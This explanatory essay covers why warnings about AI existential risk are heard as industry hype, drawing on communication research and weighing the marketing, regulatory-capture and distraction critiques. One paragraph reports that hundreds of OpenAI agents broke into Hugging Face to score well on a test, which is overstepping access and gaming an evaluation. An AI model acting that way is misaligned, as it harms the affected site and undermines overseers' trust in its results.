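# Explaining AI existential risk to people who take it for Silicon Valley hype, and what trusted messengers can do

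## What AI safety researchers fear, and why outsiders hear hype

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI leads to human extinction or permanently and severely reduces humanity's power over its own future. People have debated it since the 1990s. The idea reached a much wider public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. Many people who hear such warnings think they are marketing.

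The following conversation is invented but ordinary. Two old friends are having dinner. One works on AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems under human control, and the other asks how work is going. "I think AI could end human control of the future," the researcher says, "maybe within ten years." The friend laughs. "That's what the tech companies want you to think. It makes the product sound amazing."

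The researcher has given a conclusion without reasons, and the friend has responded by questioning who profits from it. Neither has yet addressed the other's point.

### The concern, and who shares it

Several companies are trying to build AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people and acts for long periods without supervision. People who worry about existential risk fear that such systems could pursue goals that conflict with human well-being, which researchers call misalignment, and become too capable for anyone to stop. Humanity might then die out, or survive without power. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* lists "enfeeblement" among the fears, in which people gradually hand over control until they can no longer decide, or even understand, where they are heading. A separate fear is misuse, such as someone using a capable system to make a virus that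 kills everyone.

The usual name for AI at this level is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Definitions vary, so two people arguing about AGI may be picturing different systems. In October 2026 the news outlet Cybernews surveyed 103 published AI researchers. It defined AGI, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), as AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. By that standard, 22.3% of the researchers thought AGI already existed, and only 3.9% thought it impossible. Field (2025) set a higher bar in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, defining AGI as systems that beat the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

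Some of the people who have this concern helped create modern AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", though he added that nobody knows how to estimate it. Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, has compared the current path to Russian roulette. Both remarks appear in IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Paul Christiano, who co-wrote an influential 2016 AI safety paper with a future Anthropic founder, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

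Some of the people who run AI companies also believe the risk is real. According to the Hindustan Times article, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. When a chief executive warns that his own product could cause a catastrophe, outsiders have some reason to wonder whether the warning is marketing.

Some experts are also doubters. Yann LeCun, whose work on neural networks helped found the field and who was Meta's chief AI scientist, has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). He gave a technical reason in a Paris lecture, arguing that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are very limited and offer no viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*, 2026).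 The claim that they are very limited has become hard to defend now that AI systems solve mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Whether the same methods can lead all the way to human-like intelligence is a wider question, and others share his doubts. In the Cybernews survey, 52.4% thought AGI still needed a fundamental discovery.

In surveys, some experts express both concern and scepticism about AI risk. Of the 111 AI researchers and engineers who answered Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and those interested in safety may have been more likely to reply, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Among the Cybernews respondents, nearly two thirds found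 it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, but almost half expected AI's long-term effect to be good.

### The steps a speaker forgets

Inferential distance is the number of ideas a listener still needs before the speaker's point can make sense. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk. In *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007), he observed that when an explanation fails, the explainer has usually gone back one step in the argument when they needed to go back two or more.

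Yudkowsky describes a biologist who defends evolution as "the simplest explanation". This persuades a physicist, whose education has included many examples of simple theories beating complicated ones. Someone without that education finds the remark only mildly interesting. When the argument fails to persuade them, the biologist, who thinks it is obvious, concludes that the listener is stupid, and the listener concludes that the biologist is arrogant.

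The researcher at dinner is in the same position as the biologist. The sentence about losing control of the future depends on a chain of ideas about what AI may become able to do, how training shapes its goals and why switching it off might fail. The researcher learned those ideas one at a time, over years, and no longer notices that anyone has to learn them. If the friend looks blank, the researcher naturally adds "because we don't know how to align it", which goes back only one step in the chain and relies on "align", a word the friend has never needed.

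Yudkowsky offers an evolutionary explanation for why people make this mistake so regularly. Our ancestors lived in bands of at most 200 people, without writing, where everyone shared the same background knowledge. A speaker might have to say where a new oasis was, but never had to explain what an oasis was. Yudkowsky suggests that minds formed in those conditions expect every explanation to be short. This is a conjecture, and he gives no evidence for it in the post. There is better evidence that people make the mistake, from experiments that don't depend on his explanation of its origin.

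One line of research concerns the curse of knowledge: people who know something cannot fully set it aside when they judge what others know. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, gave 51 business students reports on eight real companies and asked them to predict each company's 1980 earnings. Other students then saw the same reports with the true earnings filled in, and had to guess what the first group had predicted. Ideally they would have ignored the true figure. Their guesses moved towards it instead, and the paper expresses the pull as a weight *w*:

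guess = *w* × (true figure) + (1 − *w*) × (uninformed prediction)

A *w* of 0 means no curse, and a *w* of 1 means that the informed person assumes everyone knows the answer. In an invented example, if the first group predicted $3 and the company earned $4, a guess of $3.30 gives a *w* of 0.3. Neither paying people for accurate guesses nor telling them the right answer after each guess removed the bias. When the informed students traded assets whose value depended on the first group's predictions, the bias fell by about half.

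The paper also suggests how the curse of knowledge can work. One company's report mentioned that an acquisition had cut the previous year's earnings by about 30 cents a share. To a reader who knows that earnings then rose by about 30 cents, that line looks like the most important on the page, but a reader who doesn't know has no reason to pick it out. A safety researcher can have the same trouble with a news story about a misbehaving AI system, which looks like a plain warning to someone who already knows the theory but like another software fault to someone who doesn't.

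A better-known demonstration is an unpublished 1990 study by Elizabeth Newton, then a graduate student at Stanford. Newton asked people to tap the rhythm of a familiar song while someone else tried to name it. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads and expected listeners to name it half the time. But the listeners heard only the taps, and they named 3 songs out of 120, or 2.5%, according to Temple Law School's *BRAIN LESSONS*.

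A closely related error is the illusion of transparency. *The illusion of transparency* (1998) defined it as the tendency to overestimate how well others can discern one's internal states, and showed, for instance, that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies. *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (Keysar and Henly, 2002) extended the idea to speech. Speakers read out sentences they knew were ambiguous, such as "Angela shot the man with the gun", and tried to convey one particular meaning to a listener. According to Schonwlad's account of the study, *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, which covers 40 pairs, when speakers thought the listener had understood, the listener had misunderstood 46% of the time. The opposite error, thinking that one had failed when one had succeeded, occurred in only 12% of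 cases.

Friendship may make this worse. In *The closeness-communication bias* (2010), Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues ran a similar game with 24 married couples. Speakers expected their spouses to understand them better than strangers would, but the spouses did no better. People seem to watch a stranger's reactions more closely than those of someone they know, so a person explaining AI risk to a friend may miss signs that the friend hasn't understood.

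Good intentions do little to stop people from assuming that others know what they know. When Damen, van der Wijst and colleagues (2020) drew participants' attention to another person's perspective, both before and during the task, the participants projected their own knowledge just as much. Listeners can also overestimate how much they understand. In an experiment with Chinese speakers and listeners that Language Log quoted in *Illusions of understanding*, the listeners thought they had understood the intended meaning 85% of the time, but did so only 44% of the time. Asking listeners to put the point in their own words is therefore a better test than asking "Does that make sense?"

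None of these tasks closely resembles an argument about AI, and some research on the curse has not held up. FORRT's *The Curse of Knowledge in Reasoning About False Beliefs* lists one attempt to repeat a well-known 2007 experiment, and that attempt failed. Still, the basic effect appeared in experiments with share prices, tapped songs and spoken sentences, and it probably affects AI safety researchers too.

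In a survey of AI experts, Field asked about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Many arguments for existential risk depend on this idea, yet 63% of the experts had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Those who knew the safety literature less tended to worry less, and Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain some of the scepticism. That is possible, but a correlation cannot establish it. People who already worry have more reason to read about the subject, and the sample included safety researchers who both know the terms and are concerned about the risk.

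The most worried participants, in turn, knew slightly less about standard machine learning than the rest. A sceptical engineer may know considerably more than the person explaining AI risk about matters that directly affect whether the argument works.

### When the doubt is about the speaker

The friend at dinner questioned motives rather than asking for a missing step in the argument. That points to a trust gap, meaning doubt about a speaker's honesty, motives or competence rather than about the claim. In a respectable version of this suspicion, some critics think the largest companies publicise the dangers to attract regulation that would keep out new competitors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). LeCun said in Paris that Amodei's talk of catastrophe served partly as an ethical cloak. LeCun also runs an AI company and has a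 rival approach to promote, so a listener could suspect his motives too.

Suppose a researcher responds to a friend who suspects hype by spending five more minutes explaining goals, training and shutdown. This doesn't address the friend's doubt, which is about where the story comes from and who gains by it. A good salesman would also have fluent technical answers. Every added detail about how powerful these systems may become could even deepen the suspicion, because the friend thinks the companies want people to repeat such claims. Even if the argument is flawless, the friend could conclude that the researcher has fallen for the hype.

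The researcher might instead talk about motive and say, "No AI company pays me, and I'd be delighted to be wrong." A friend who has known the researcher for years may believe this at once and still ask, "So why wouldn't somebody just switch it off?" The researcher's sincerity doesn't answer that question, because honest people often believe false things. The question is also a reasonable one, since 35% of the experts in Field's survey agreed that people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly.

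Something similar happened in public after Coxon's resignation. Coxon expected to be accused of hype and wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) defended Coxon against personal attacks. Marcus accepted that someone who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic could testify to what people there believe, which left open whether those beliefs are true. But he told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030, and complained that constant attention to such scenarios had made AI's real harms worse.

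In practice, each of the two gaps makes the other worse. When a claim seems absurd and listeners can't see the reasoning behind it, the easiest explanation is that the speaker is selling something. Yudkowsky makes the similar point that a speaker who says something with no visible support looks like a liar or an idiot. The friend's remark about tech companies may therefore come from a long-held distrust of the industry or from a missing step in the argument, and the wording would be the same either way.

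### A missing step or a flaw

Someone who wants to win an argument can use the idea of inferential distance to explain away any disagreement, by claiming that whoever rejects the conclusion is missing some step. Yudkowsky warns speakers not even to hint that they are many steps ahead, because the audience will find them condescending. The chance that the speaker is wrong is a better reason for restraint.

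When a conclusion does not follow from what a speaker has said so far, the speaker may have skipped a step, or the argument may have a hole in it. The listener cannot tell which by thinking harder, and has no duty to assume that the speaker has good reasons. One of Field's participants, after reading a short text about AI risk, objected that its author had extrapolated "naively from a graph". The text may have left out good reasons to expect the trend to continue, or there may have been none. Telling the participant "You have not understood" would not settle the question. The speaker has to give the reasons, and the listener may still find them too weak.

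## Is the warning industry marketing? Testing the charge

A friend who says over dinner that tech companies want people to fear AI is making a short version of the hype charge, the claim that warnings about AGI serve the AI industry. People can mean different things by this charge. Some mean that warnings advertise AI products by making them look powerful, and others that warnings lead governments to write rules that suit the largest companies. Many add the distraction argument, that talk of future catastrophe draws attention and money away from the harm AI does now. Still others think the worry is confined to a small subculture whose members have persuaded one another of it.

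Each claim in the marketing charge needs its own evidence, and a listener can accept one without the rest. None of them implies that AI is safe, just as a locksmith's profit from talk of burglary doesn't imply that a street has no burglars.

### Fear as a sales pitch

Critics think AI companies' warnings of extinction are partly a boast, because a technology that could end civilisation must be extraordinarily powerful, and investors and customers pay for power. The warnings can also make a company look unusually honest, since most companies play down the dangers of what they sell. Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), published in Jacobin, makes the left-wing case that insiders who warn of extinction mean that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026)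 makes a similar argument to the business readers of Fortune.

Critics who call the warnings marketing can point to earlier cases. In 2019 OpenAI held back GPT-2, an early language model, as too dangerous for general release. It eventually released the model, and according to the Straits Times column *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, the only result was more curiosity about what OpenAI was building. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected companies access to its Mythos model, which could find unknown flaws in widely used software. It announced the decision with a slick video while preparing to sell shares to the public. The column also cites studies, some from the 1940s, in which speakers became more persuasive by admitting weaknesses in their case, especially with educated or sceptical audiences. If that applies here, a company that admits its product is dangerous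 makes the product look powerful and itself look honest.

A sincere critic who detests AI companies can still advertise for them by repeating what they say about their products. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, uses the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts sellers' inflated claims but turns the promises into threats. Vice admitted in a podcast episode about the idea, *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, that its own technology desk was often fond of the genre. Vinsel has also complained, according to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, that academics who denounce the harms of technology often go on to study newly hyped inventions that few people use yet.

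Some evidence supports the charge that the warnings are marketing. Investors do not seem to mind them. *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, September 2026) described the prospect of an AI apocalypse as "surprisingly bullish". Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, told a conference in 2015 that AI would probably end the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies". Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* suggests he may have been joking.

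Amodei has described how looking responsible helps a company hire staff whom every AI company wants. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he explains that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Those rivals then take an interest in the practice, and customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. Amodei presents this as a way to make the whole industry safer, and says that Anthropic has often given up revenue for its mission.

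The charge is harder to square with the timing, because the worry about losing control of AI is older than the companies accused of inventing it. In 1965 the mathematician Irving John Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine that can improve its own intelligence keeps getting better at doing so. By 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, there was a detailed literature on losing control of such a machine. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, say on the book's website that they told Altman and Elon Musk that founding OpenAI seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger (*Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*). This is their own account, and they have a book to sell. The companies may still have found a use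 for the worry later.

The people who share the worry are also more varied than the charge suggests. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, signed it, as did Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of others. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that the signatories included academics, politicians, philanthropists and members of civil society groups. Professors may gain attention or grants from alarming claims, but they usually don't run a company whose value those claims could raise.

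Hinton had announced that same month that he was leaving Google, mainly so that he could speak freely. An employee who wanted to promote Google's products would have had no reason to leave. He was 75, so leaving was a smaller sacrifice than it would have been for a researcher in mid-career, but it removed the most obvious connection between his warnings and a company's sales.

If the warnings are advertising, they also carry large risks for the companies. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* points out that politicians have used them to call for hearings and for pauses in building data centres, just when OpenAI and Anthropic need fast growth to justify their valuations. It accepts that individual whistleblowers can benefit from podcasts, book deals and jobs with campaign groups, but that is a different motive from the one alleged in the hype charge.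 Employees have also raised concerns that the companies did not publicise. Allen's *AI employees sound alarm* (2026) reports that Madison Mills of Axios spoke to more than two dozen sources in November 2026 and found that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Some wanted training to stop. Anonymous employees' claims are hard to check, but complaints that executives have lost touch with the dangers seem unlikely to be marketing.

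Criti-hype is a serious fault only if it exaggerates how powerful AI is. That was a fair suspicion about GPT-2, but it has been weaker since July 2026. That month, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own) worked together to break into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, in order to do well on a test. Outsiders no longer have to take a company's word that these systems can do unusual things, though the incident doesn't show that AI could kill everyone.

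### Rules that suit the largest companies

Regulatory capture happens when an industry comes to control the rules or officials meant to restrain it. Safety rules can help large companies because many compliance costs are fixed. A hypothetical compulsory audit costing $5 million a year would hardly matter to a company with $10 billion in revenue but would ruin one with $5 million. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a conservative opinion piece, cites the US airline industry as a precedent. Its regulator, the Civil Aeronautics Board, approved no new major carrier in 40 years.

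This argument became prominent on 12 September 2026, when Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. He wanted outside evaluators with desks inside the companies, joint action by democratic governments and industry, and talks with China. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. The next day David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump on science and technology, told them to go ahead and slow down. In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he argued that OpenAI and Anthropic were already the only companies at the frontier, so they could slow down if their unreleased models frightened them. Insisting on their preferred rules first, he said, would be "just another bid for regulatory capture".

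The executives had already given a reason for not going first. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei both said they would prefer a slower pace, but that no company could manage it alone. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would gain if all held back but each loses by holding back alone. An agreement between competitors to slow down might also break American competition law, which is why Amodei wanted the government involved. Sacks thought this was a pretext for forming a cartel. The dispute is therefore partly about whether two or three companies could slow down without being overtaken, and partly about whether the law would let them agree to do so.

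In September there was little action to judge by. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* added in its headline that nobody seemed willing to slow down. In March 2023, too, no company had paused after Musk and others signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. But VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that by the end of November 2026 Anthropic had postponed its releases and delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. Six weeks is short, but no law required the delay, and it partly does what Sacks had asked for.

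But Sacks had also given a selfish reason for slowing down. After the Hugging Face break-in, he wrote, the companies faced huge liability if their products caused a damaging cyberattack, and customers wanted reliable models anyway. Anyone who accepts both this reason and the original challenge can explain either slowing down or refusing to as self-interest, so nothing the companies do can count as evidence against the charge.

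On 30 November Amodei proposed laws that would require risk assessments and audits and let the government block the training of dangerous models. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Sacks again called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, because big laboratories could absorb its fixed costs but the many small firms that adapt models for business could not. The strength of this objection depends on who would have to comply. Rules that applied only to companies training the most powerful models would spare most start-ups but burden any newcomer trying to build such models. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that anyone can download and alter.

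A critic can believe the warnings are sincere and still distrust the proposals. Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, believes that Amodei means what he says. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that every one of Amodei's September proposals would benefit Anthropic, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. He doubts that evaluators inside AI companies would stay independent, since they would sit beside people who earn several times as much and many would end up applying for jobs there. Bank supervisors can work inside banks, he says, because the government puts them there and can impose heavy fines. Karpf therefore wants tougher government regulation. Sacks wants less regulation, but he also objects to the plan because he thinks it serves Anthropic.

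The industry's lobbying also makes the purpose of the warnings unclear. Companies that wanted strict rules would presumably fund politicians who support them. Yet Leading the Future, a pro-AI network of political funds backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, says OpenAI ultimately wants to stop states from regulating AI, and that OpenAI replies that it works with both parties and with state governments. The same article reports that Anthropic has generally opposed letting federal law override state laws on AI, but that a bill it put forward in autumn 2026 included such a provision, and one of its policy officials later retreated from parts of it.

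Curi also found that the warnings had annoyed the people who would have to write the rules. Lawmakers and White House advisers complained about executives who alternated between promising prosperity and warning of doom, and Senator Bernie Moreno wrote to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary". If the warnings were meant to win support in Washington, they were failing, and by early December Congress had passed no new law. The companies clearly care about the rules and spend money trying to shape them. That is a good reason to have someone else draft the rules, but it is much less useful for judging whether the danger is real.

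### The distraction argument

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that the industry uses fear to deflect evidence of harm, whereas in the earlier versions of the charge it uses fear to gain something. He works for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making. In 1953, he writes, American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence about smoking by asking for more research, a tactic other industries copied. He argues that AI companies, faced with evidence of discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information, responded in a new way, by talking about much larger harms that hadn't happened yet. This made the present harms look small and suggested that only the companies could control what they had built.

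Kayser-Bril supports this with a sequence of events. American government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the wording of the extinction statement in a speech and moments later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Within months, he says, she was pushing to weaken the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The sequence is suggestive, but ChatGPT came out between the 2021 documents and the speech, and it gave politicians another reason to reconsider what AI might do. Kayser-Bril also attributes the statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who signed it but did not publish it.

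Critics can make the distraction argument without accusing anyone of distracting the public on purpose. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that governments can pass only so many laws each year, academics can study only so many problems, and people tend to look where others are looking. They conclude that making extinction a global priority must take something away from work on surveillance, biased decisions or jobs. They compare extinction by AI with an asteroid strike, which could also end humanity, but people spend little on preventing one because it is unlikely and other problems are more pressing.

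They also describe how rules written for one danger could make another worse. Banning the free release of powerful models might help keep a rogue system from spreading, but it could also make AI harder to inspect and strengthen monopolies. They want research on extinction to continue, but with a lower priority. Their argument depends heavily on their belief that extinction by a rogue AI is very unlikely, and someone who puts the chance at 10% will not find the asteroid comparison persuasive. One of the four is a vice president at Google, which counts against the claim that the whole industry wants the public to worry about extinction. Nick Clegg, while he was Meta's president of global affairs, also said that attention should go to current problems.

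Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of extinction diverts people's attention from AI's demonstrated harms. They cite a 2023 article by the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender as a source of this critique, which also holds that such talk suits technology companies. In three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in all, people read either nothing or five news headlines with short opening texts. Each group's headlines were about existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely it was and how much it would matter.

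The table gives the effect of reading the existential-risk headlines, compared with reading nothing. The adjusted p-value, which is corrected for the number of tests, is roughly the chance of seeing an effect at least that large if the headlines did nothing. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 (3,000 people, US) | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
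| | 3 (4,800 people, US) | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 (3,000 people, US and UK) | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

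The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm. Had they also distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings for those harms should have fallen, but most rose slightly or stayed about the same. The exception was a drop of 0.42 in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened. That drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not reappear in the larger Study 3. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

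This is good evidence against the idea that a few frightening headlines make ordinary readers stop caring about bias or lost jobs. It doesn't settle Richards and colleagues' argument. A participant can rate two dangers as serious without giving anything up, but a parliament with time for one AI bill has to choose, and so does a foundation with a fixed budget. The experiments also measured opinions straight after a single exposure, whereas the critics complain about years of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the questions of funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

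Swoboda and colleagues looked at what institutions do and set out the distraction argument in steps. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: hype and investment increase, technology executives dominate the policy debate, companies steer discussion towards the future, and politicians write laws for future AI. The second is that these effects, if they occur, distract from present harms.

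Swoboda and colleagues found little support for the first premise. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT probably caused both the investment and the worry about existential risk. Technology executives have dominated policy debates on many subjects, usually while playing risks down. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed the one about catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. The second premise is doubtful because attention to one kind of risk can spread to others, although the researchers accept that some trade-offs exist. Cleaning biased data out of a training set, for example, may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

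One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so a sceptic may want to check the reasoning carefully. The main weakness is that we cannot tell from the existing laws on deepfakes how many more there would have been if nobody had mentioned extinction. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers for *AI going rogue?*, think the influence on policy is already visible. Their examples include von der Leyen's speech and the Californian bill that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft and Newsom vetoed. These examples show that the worry has reached lawmakers, but to show that it is a distraction, a critic would also need to find work on present harms that lost time, money or votes as a result.

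The same document can also express both kinds of concern. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation. But the committee also said that catastrophic risks, though less likely, could not be ruled out.

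### A small world

The last version of the charge is about where the worry comes from. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace it to a group of overlapping movements they call TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Several of these look forward to enhanced humans or a far larger future civilisation, and longtermism gives great moral weight to people who may live in the distant future. Critics who follow this line argue that the fear of a godlike AI has the same roots as the hope for one. In 2023 the Washington Post called the risk hypothetical and traced it to thought experiments "at the fringes of tech culture". *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on how people judge extreme risks, quotes this description in order to dispute it. Writers on the global South add that wealthy people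 in rich countries find it easier to worry about future suffering than about suffering AI already contributes to elsewhere.

Much of the description is accurate. *The AI safety movement needs normies* calls AI safety "deeply entangled" with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by careful calculation and that sent money and people into early safety research. The two share donors and conferences. Worries about safety also helped create the companies that safety researchers now fear. Bostrom's book helped inspire OpenAI, and Amodei says concern about risk led him to found Anthropic. Daniel Filan, a safety researcher quoted in Transformer, observed that if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might think something had gone wrong.

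The links extend to the people who are supposed to check the companies. According to Townhall, the first three accounts to spread Coxon's resignation post belong to people who run groups funded through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs donations from Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor. Amodei suggested METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as an evaluator. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says METR's funders include Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister Daniela. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Both articles are hostile, and a shared donor doesn't prove that anyone takes orders. But people who know and fund one another may find it hard to deliver an unwelcome verdict, and outsiders can't easily tell whether those ties have influenced one.

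The subculture is less uniform than its critics suggest. Bareis and colleagues list the investor Marc Andreessen among the people who helped bring existential risk into American policymaking, yet he has dismissed campaigns about AI risk as propaganda. People with similar reading habits and friends have ended up wanting to speed AI up, slow it down or stop it. Concern has also spread well beyond this group. In 2023 Lina Khan, who fought technology companies as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave what she called an optimistic estimate of about 15% for the chance of AI killing everyone.

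An idea's origin doesn't determine whether it is true, but it does affect how strongly the number of believers counts as evidence. A community that attracts worried people will contain many of them whether or not there is anything to worry about.

### What an interested witness is worth

A speaker's motive matters when listeners can't check a claim themselves and have only the fact that someone made it to go on. How much weight a warning deserves then depends on how likely the speaker would have been to give it if there were no danger. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this.

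Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, and then a chief executive warns about it. The listener thinks the executive would be 80% likely to give this warning if the danger were real and 60% likely if it were not, since warnings also bring publicity. Out of 1,000 such cases, the danger would be real in 100, and the executive would warn in 80 of them. The executive would also warn in 540 of the other 900. The danger would be real in 80 of those 620 cases with a warning, so the listener should become slightly more worried, raising the estimate from 10% to about 13%.

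A statement against interest is a claim that costs the speaker something. Suppose an engineer would have to give up a job and shares in order to speak. The listener puts the probability of a warning at 40% if the danger is real and only 10% if it is not. Now there are 40 true warnings and 90 false ones, and 40 out of 130 is about 31%. The general formula is:

chance after the warning = *p* × *a* / (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

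Here *p* is the listener's belief beforehand, *a* is the probability of the warning if the danger is real, and *b* is its probability if the danger is not. The warning should change that belief more when the ratio of *a* to *b* is higher. The engineer is less likely than the executive to speak at all, but the engineer's warning is four times as likely if the danger is real, while the executive's is only a third more likely.

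Giving something up to speak out helps show that a speaker is sincere, but sincere people can be wrong. If the engineer joined the company already convinced that AI would end the world, the probability of a resignation might be 40% if the danger is real and 30% if it is not. After the resignation, the probability that the danger is real would be about 13%, the same as for the executive. The small world of AI safety matters most here. To judge a resignation, a listener needs to know what the person gave up and whether something they learned inside the company changed their mind.

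Repetition can also mislead listeners. If two engineers reach their views separately and each gives a warning of the first kind, at a personal sacrifice, the listener's belief should rise from 10% to 64%. If the second engineer merely repeats the first, it should stay at the 31% justified by the first warning. Real speakers usually fall somewhere between these cases. Many of the hundreds of people who signed the 2023 statement had read the same books and seen who else was signing, so their signatures did not amount to hundreds of independent warnings. A signatory who had reached the conclusion through independent work would add more evidence than several who trusted Hinton.

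Applying the method to the record shows where the researcher and the friend disagree. Hinton's departure looks more like the engineer's warning than the executive's. Amodei's call for a slowdown is harder to classify, because it lost Anthropic goodwill and some time but might also protect its lead. The researcher may think Amodei was unlikely to make the call unless the danger was real, while the friend may think he would have made it anyway. They can argue the point with evidence about money, timing and what the company did next, without having to call each other naive.

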